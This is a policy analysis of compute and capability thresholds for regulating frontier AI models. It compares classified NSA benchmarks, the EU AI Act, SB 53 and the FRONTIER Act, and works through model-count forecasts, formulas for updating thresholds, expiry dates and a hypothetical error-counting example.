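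Hickok points out that smaller companies and researchers cannot find out what the threshold is, how officials set it or how consistently they apply it. Even at a participating company, developers without a security clearance may not learn how their model scored.

Mistakes are also harder to find in a classified test because far fewer people can examine it. Expert vetting missed many errors in FrontierMath. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA Director both sets the standard and applies it, with no outside expert able to catch errors. It proposes that federally funded research centres with suitable clearances check the assessments. That would add some time and cost, but it would allow outside review without making the questions public.

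Secrecy is easier to defend while the scheme remains voluntary, because no company can be fined for misjudging a threshold it was not allowed to see. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the voluntary design could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part. It notes, however, that the administration separately required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. That action may give companies reason to doubt that they can freely refuse to take part.

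### The order since August

The agencies had until 1 August 2026 to finish the benchmarking process and the voluntary framework. A White House official confirmed in early August that the framework was final but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified and that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft of the framework. The framework was not classified, but the White House had not published it.

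Little is public about its use since then. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in late August that the NSA's deputy director would not say which companies were taking part. If the NSA could test every model, it would not need an initial filter, though testing them all would take a lot of work. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported that outsiders did not know which models the framework covered. There is therefore no public evidence yet of whether the test separates dangerous models from harmless ones, or how often the NSA changes the threshold.

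The rules compare as follows:

| Law or proposal | Metric | Number of conditions | Value | Who updates it, and how often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, presumption | Training compute | One | More than 10^25 operations | The Commission, when necessary |
| EU AI Act, designation | Capability, size, reach and other criteria | Seven criteria without weights | No overall value | The Commission, with no fixed interval |
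| California SB 53, large developers | Training compute and revenue | Two | More than 10^26 operations and $500 million a year | The legislature, after yearly recommendations |
| FRONTIER Act (bill), all frontier developers | Training compute | One | More than 10^26 operations | An Under Secretary, who reviews it at least every two years and can only raise it |
| FRONTIER Act (bill), large developers | Training compute, revenue and AI spending | Three | As above, with revenue above $50 million and spending of at least $1 billion over 36 months | As above |
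| FRONTIER Act (bill), very large developers | Training compute, revenue and AI spending | Three | As above, with revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion over 36 months | As above |
| Executive Order 14409 | Cyber capability | Not public | Classified | The NSA Director, with no stated interval |

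## Setting a threshold that stays valid

Most of these laws let someone change the threshold, but an official with that power still has to decide what the new value should achieve. A threshold can stay valid in at least three senses:

- It keeps covering every model above a fixed level of capability.
- It keeps covering the most advanced models of the day.
- It keeps the number of regulated developers, or of models to assess, within what the regulator can handle.

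A compute threshold can't stay fixed, cover the same capability, and keep pace with the largest training runs for long. Suppose a regulator sets the threshold at 10^25 operations, and better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year. To cover the same capability after three years, the regulator would have to lower the threshold to 10^25 / 3^3, or about 3.7 × 10^23. If the largest training runs grow fivefold each year, keeping pace with them would mean raising it to 10^25 × 5^3, or 1.25 × 10^27. The two values differ by a factor of about 3,400. If better methods cut the compute needed to a sixth each year instead, the factor would be 27,000.

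Keeping the number of covered models steady also requires raising the threshold, though less steeply. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) projects about as many models above 10^26 operations at the end of 2026 as there were above 10^25 at the end of 2024, and slightly more above 10^27 at the end of 2028. On those figures, raising the threshold tenfold every two years would keep the number of covered models at about 25.

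| What stays constant | Change per year | 10^25 after three years |
|---|---|---|
| The capability covered | Divide by 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| The total number of models covered | Multiply by about 3.2 | 3.2 × 10^26 |
| The distance from the largest training run | Multiply by 5 | 1.25 × 10^27 |

Technical facts cannot settle which of these rows a legislature should choose. Better measurements of algorithmic efficiency would make the first row more precise, but the legislature would still have to decide whether it wanted that row. Erben and colleagues leave open whether regulators should aim to learn what is coming from the first models to cross the threshold or to cover every model with a particular capability. They prefer to use compute to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, because tracking a fixed capability gets harder as methods improve.

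The fivefold growth is at the top of the four- to fivefold range they give for 2018 to 2024. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 used 2.1 × 10^25 operations and that training Grok 3, released 23 months later, used 4.6 × 10^26, an increase of almost exactly fivefold a year. But the growth came in jumps. Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra used 5 × 10^25 in 2023, and no model for which Epoch has a figure exceeded that until Grok 3, which used nine times as much.

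Continued growth in training compute depends on money. The median scenario in Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) has it growing 4.6-fold a year until 2030, when the hardware for the largest run would cost $200 billion. In the conservative scenario, spending levels off at $30 billion. If the largest runs stopped growing, a threshold tied to their size would stay the same, but one tied to a fixed capability would still have to fall.

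### Society's ability to cope

Risk also depends on attackers, defenders and institutions, and these change over time. If software companies learn to use AI to repair flaws before attackers find them, hacking skills that were dangerous in 2026 may do little damage in 2029.

A regulator who wanted to hold risk constant, rather than capability, would need a second rate:

T(t) = T₀ × (s/r)^t

Here T₀ is the initial threshold, r is the factor by which algorithmic efficiency grows each year, and s is the factor by which the capability society can tolerate changes each year, measured by the compute needed to reach it with the original methods. If r and s are both 3, the threshold stays at 10^25. If r is 3 and s is 1.5, the threshold falls to 1.25 × 10^24 after three years. If society becomes more vulnerable and s is 0.8, the threshold falls to 1.9 × 10^23 over the same period, lower than it would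 for a fixed capability.

Nobody knows how to measure s, and it would differ between dangers, since patching software does nothing to stop a biological virus. A single threshold for all dangers would have to track the danger to which society was adapting most slowly. Heim and Koessler would raise the threshold if the models above it turned out to pose little risk, as would Erben and colleagues. Model evaluations can supply some of the evidence about that risk, but they don't test the hospitals or power grids that a model might be used against.

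### How many models a threshold covers

Kumar and Manning's forecast uses Epoch AI's database of notable models, and they fitted it to 296 models from 2017 to 2023. It has four main steps:

1. Project the total computing power used for AI. Historical training data suggest growth of 6.3-fold a year, and an analysis of chips and data centres suggests 3.4-fold. Kumar and Manning give the second figure three times the weight of the first, which produces about 4.1-fold.
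2. Assign 40% of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to experiments and to running models.
3. Assume that the largest run takes between 5% and 50% of the training compute, and divide the training compute among size bands as in the past. Models within a factor of ten of the largest run get about 90%, and those in the next band down about 9%.
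4. Fill each band with randomly sized models until its compute runs out, and count the models above each threshold.

They ran this 1,000 times with different inputs. The table gives the median result for each year, with the range that contains 90% of the runs:

| Threshold | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25, total to date | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
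| Above 10^26, total to date | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run, new that year | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |

The first two rows are running totals, while the last counts only new models, so subtracting one year's median from the next in the first two rows gives a fairer comparison. In 2028, a fixed threshold of 10^25 would cover about 48 new models, one of 10^26 about 34, and the relative threshold 15.

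Kumar and Manning checked the method against 2020 to 2023, and all the actual counts fell within its 90% ranges. They call this considerable evidence that the forecast will hold, but that seems too strong because they had used the same years to fit it. Many of the ranges were also wide. For models above 10^23 operations in 2023, the range was 36 to 128 and the actual count was 54.

Comparing the forecast with later data is a better test. Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP has 33 entries, the latest from mid-2025. A straight line between the forecast's 23 models at the end of 2024 and 45 at the end of 2025 gives 34 for that date. The forecast is close to the actual count, but Epoch had already counted 30 models when the forecast came out in April. The list does not extend to 2026, so it can't be used to test the forecast of 51 to 119 models by the end of that year.

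Even the count of 33 is uncertain. Epoch grades only nine of the compute estimates as high-precision. When developers disclose too little, Epoch often infers compute from benchmark scores, and in its tests these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It also lists 22 other models that are probably below 10^25 but might not be. A regulator would have better figures if developers had to report to it.

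Epoch AI also forecast the number of models above 10^26. It expected about 30 by the start of 2027, with 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one, compared with Kumar and Manning's 24. Both forecasts extrapolate from the same database, so their agreement is less reassuring than agreement between independent forecasts would be. Erben and colleagues also used Epoch's data, and their projections of the number of models above 10^25, for dates up to August 2026, ranged from 25 to 2,007.

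These figures don't show how many models a particular law would cover. Some Chinese models never reach the European market, and a video generator may not count as general-purpose, but companies that modify someone else's model may acquire duties of their own. The 33 models on Epoch's list come from only 12 developers, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of the models. A developer can write one risk framework for all its models but has to evaluate each model separately.

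A regulator is likely to run short of people to evaluate models. The EU added 38 staff to its AI Office when enforcement began in August 2026, according to Financial Express' *Europe's stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. If a thorough assessment took five people six months, and all 38 did nothing else, they could assess about 15 models a year. That would be enough for the models above the relative threshold. A fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP would cover about 40 new models in 2027, which would take 100 people to assess.

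### A fixed value with a power to amend

The simplest design is a number that stays the same until an official or a legislature changes it. Developers know what threshold applies to them, and the regulator can consider evidence that a formula would leave out. The design needs someone with the authority, staff and willingness to change the number, and it fails if nobody does. The EU's threshold, for instance, is still at its original value. The design also fails if the number can be moved in only one direction, as would be the case under the FRONTIER Act.

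The interval between reviews determines how far the threshold can drift. With reviews every six months, the largest runs grow by a factor of about 2.2 between reviews, and the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 1.7. With reviews every two years, the factors are 25 and 9.

Erben and colleagues propose that the enforcement authority review the threshold twice a year with technical experts. They would consider how many models are above the threshold, how much more capable recent models have become, and how far methods have improved. They would then set the threshold based on how much compute the largest training runs are expected to use at the end of the period. They would also publish a non-binding range for future thresholds, because a training run takes two to six months and a developer should not find the rules changed partway through. A breakthrough could justify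 an emergency change.

The procedure is designed to raise the threshold. Erben and colleagues would lower it only as a last resort, because a lower threshold would cover many older and weaker models. They prefer to handle a capable small model by other means, such as designation under the AI Act.

The same study later leans towards continuous assessment by a permanent body, because periodic reviews can miss trends and developers can time their releases around known review dates. However, under continuous assessment, a developer could become subject to the rules without warning. The two proposals are compatible if permanent staff follow the evidence all year but change the threshold only on published dates, except in emergencies.

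For now, Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU threshold to 10^26. By Kumar and Manning's median estimates, that would bring in about 17 new models in 2026, which fits the target of 10 to 20. It would bring in 23 in 2027, so the threshold would need raising again almost at once.

### Adjustment by formula

A law could instead include a schedule, for example dividing the threshold by three or multiplying it by five each year. The threshold then changes without further action, and developers can look up its value for any future date.

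The rate is hard to choose because errors compound. If lawmakers assume that methods improve threefold each year and the true rate is sixfold, the threshold will be 8 times too high after three years and 32 times too high after five. Published estimates of the rate differ by far more than a factor of two. A schedule that follows the largest training runs has the same problem if spending on them levels off.

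A falling threshold also brings existing models under the rule without any change to the models themselves. If the threshold started at 10^25 operations and fell by a factor of three each year, a model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations would be covered after about eight months. After three years, the rule would cover BLOOM, which was trained with about 4.2 × 10^23 operations, although much smaller models now outperform it.

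If the threshold falls over time, the law could apply to each model the threshold in force when its training ended. Older models needed more compute to reach the same capability, so a higher threshold suits them. Erben and colleagues regard date requirements as a significant complication, but with a published schedule of thresholds the complication seems modest, at least while training has a clear end date. Some developers may be moving towards updating models continuously, and the law would then need a rule for which update counts as the end of training.

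### A value relative to the largest run

Kumar and Manning describe a relative threshold in which the regulator notes the largest existing model at the start of each three-month period. For those three months, the rule covers any new model at least a tenth as large. The threshold adjusts automatically to any rate of growth, and its main attraction is that it is forecast to cover a steady 14 to 16 models a year.

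A threshold set at a tenth of the largest run depends heavily on one figure, which the run's developer may prefer to keep secret. Before Grok 3, the largest run with a figure on Epoch's list was 5 × 10^25 FLOP, so the threshold would have been 5 × 10^24. Grok 3 would have raised it to 4.6 × 10^25 at the next update. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which matched Grok 3 about a week later, took about 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP by Epoch's estimate, well above the old threshold but below the new one. Because the threshold would have stayed fixed for each three-month period, the rule would still have covered Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but it would not have covered an identical model released in the following period.

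Basing the threshold on several large runs would make it less sensitive to any one of them. The third-largest run with a figure on Epoch's list is GPT-4.5, at 6.4 × 10^25. A threshold set at a tenth of that, 6.4 × 10^24, would have covered every model on the list for which Epoch has a figure. Using several runs would also make it harder for a developer to raise the threshold by publicising one enormous run, a kind of strategic disclosure that Erben and colleagues warn about.

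Another version covers a fixed number of models. Epoch AI classifies a model as "frontier" in its database if it was among the five largest by training compute when it was released. This is convenient for research, but under a law that used the same rule, a developer planning a training run could not tell whether its model would be covered without knowing what its competitors were about to release.

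None of these versions consistently covers models with a given capability. A model with dangerous skills does not become safer when another company trains a larger one, and the gap between the threshold and the compute needed for those skills widens each year as algorithms become more efficient.

### Compute first, capability tests second

This design uses compute as an initial filter, and only later test results can lead to restrictions. The article in Transformer adds a way to move the threshold, which would start above the compute used for GPT-4 and below what people then expected GPT-5 to use. If tests at that level found nothing dangerous, the regulator would raise the threshold and wait for the next generation of models.

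A regulator can reasonably raise the threshold after models pass their tests, but the results go out of date. Suppose this year's models trained with up to 10^26 operations all pass, and the regulator raises the threshold to 10^26. If methods improve threefold in a year, next year's model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations will be about as capable as one trained with 1.5 × 10^26 today. Nobody has tested a model that capable, and the new threshold exempts it. A year later, the original results would justify a threshold of only about 3.3 × 10^25.

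The starting value has a similar weakness, because it depends on guessing how much compute the next generation of models will take to train. GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, so a threshold set just below the amount expected for GPT-5 might have missed it.

### Compute or capability, whichever comes first

A law can also cover a model if it meets either of two conditions. According to Transformer, various versions of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, covered models above a level of compute or spending, and also models with similar capabilities. The legislature passed a narrower version, which the governor vetoed. As Pistillo and colleagues note, that version required both more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in computing costs, with a separate rule for fine-tuned models.

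The second route catches efficient models that a compute threshold misses, as long as someone tests them. If only the developer tests a small model, the developer controls whether the law applies. A regulator could run a few cheap benchmarks on every widely used model, but this would happen only after the model's release.

The phrase "similar capabilities" also needs a reference date. If it means similar to a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024, the level stays fixed and more models reach it every year, whereas if the comparison is to a model trained with that much compute today, the level rises as methods improve. A small change in wording would switch the law from the first sense of validity to something closer to the second.

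### A capability score tied to a reference model

The JRC's score uses a known model such as GPT-4o as the standard and covers any model that performs at least as well. This is the most direct way to keep capability fixed, since nobody has to estimate algorithmic efficiency. This approach requires benchmarks that work for both old and new models, access to the reference model, and honest testing.

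If a threshold is tied to a fixed capability, such as matching GPT-4o, the number of models it covers will grow without limit, because matching that capability takes less compute each year and more developers can do it. Epoch AI counted at least 324 models by May 2025 that had probably taken more than 10^23 operations to train. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, models of that size will eventually meet any fixed standard. A regulator with 38 staff would then either lighten the duties or choose a stronger reference model. Choosing a stronger model would keep the workload down, but the threshold would no longer track a fixed capability.

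### Expiry dates

A threshold with an expiry date lapses on that date unless the regulator or legislature renews it. This prevents an outdated value from staying in force through neglect, but someone still has to decide where the threshold should be.

The regulator can work out a suitable date from the error it will tolerate:

t = ln(m) / ln(q)

Here m is the largest factor by which the threshold may be wrong, and q is the factor by which the right value changes each year. If m is three, the threshold should last one year when efficiency improves threefold annually and about seven months when it improves sixfold. A threshold that tracks the size of training runs should last about eight months if they grow fivefold annually. These intervals are probably too short if the legislature itself has to renew the number.

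The main weakness of an expiry date is that there may be no agreement on a new number when the old one expires. If the duties lapse with the old number, opponents of the law only have to delay. If the old number continues, the expiry date achieves nothing. A better default would be a number that neither side likes, such as a third of the old one. Developers would then want a review as much as anyone. Even so, a busy regulator could renew the same number each time without looking at the evidence.

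### Counting the errors

A threshold can cover models that the rule was not meant for, and it can miss models that the rule was meant for. Here are eight hypothetical models, three years after a law set its threshold at 10^25 FLOP. A model counts as "dangerous" if a thorough assessment would find a dangerous capability, whether or not anyone carries one out.

| Model | Training compute | General score | Dangerous |
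|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 × 10^27 | 92 | Yes |
| 2 | 3 × 10^26 | 88 | Yes |
| 3, efficiently trained | 8 × 10^25 | 86 | Yes |
| 4, inefficiently trained | 2 × 10^25 | 52 | No |
| 5, distilled from model 2 | 6 × 10^24 | 78 | Yes |
| 6 | 2 × 10^24 | 55 | No |
| 7 | 9 × 10^23 | 48 | No |
| 8, specialist in virology | 5 × 10^23 | 35 | Yes |

The next table counts the errors of three designs, first for a rule that is meant to cover all the dangerous models and then for one that is meant to cover the three most advanced:

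| Design | Value now | Dangerous models: wrongly included | Dangerous models: missed | Most advanced models: wrongly included | Most advanced models: missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed value | 10^25 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| A tenth of the largest run | 1.2 × 10^26 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Cut to a third each year | 3.7 × 10^23 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The yearly cut misses none of the five dangerous models, but only because it covers all eight models. It covers the virology specialist by luck, and would miss a similar model trained with 3 × 10^23 operations. The relative threshold includes no model wrongly but misses three of the five dangerous ones. For a rule about the most advanced models, the relative threshold misclassifies one model, while the yearly cut misclassifies five.

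If the fixed threshold also covered any model with a general score of at least 70, it would catch model 5 without including any additional harmless models, but it would still miss model 8.

Unnecessary assessments are more visible than missed models. The developer of model 4 pays for an unnecessary assessment and can complain, while nobody complains that model 8 was missed because nobody has tested it. A regulator who responds mainly to complaints will therefore tend to raise the threshold.

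The small table also understates the cost of a low threshold, because in reality there are many more small models than large ones. In the table, moving from the fixed value to the yearly cut finds two more dangerous models and adds two unnecessary assessments. Suppose instead that the lower threshold brought in 300 models, of which two were dangerous, and each assessment cost $1 million. The regulator and the developers would together spend $300 million, or $150 million for each dangerous model found.

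A cheap screening test before the full assessment would change the total cost. If screening cost $10,000 a model and only the 20 highest scorers were fully assessed, the total would be $23 million. This works only if both dangerous models are among those 20, so the screening would have to include a biology test to find a specialist like model 8.
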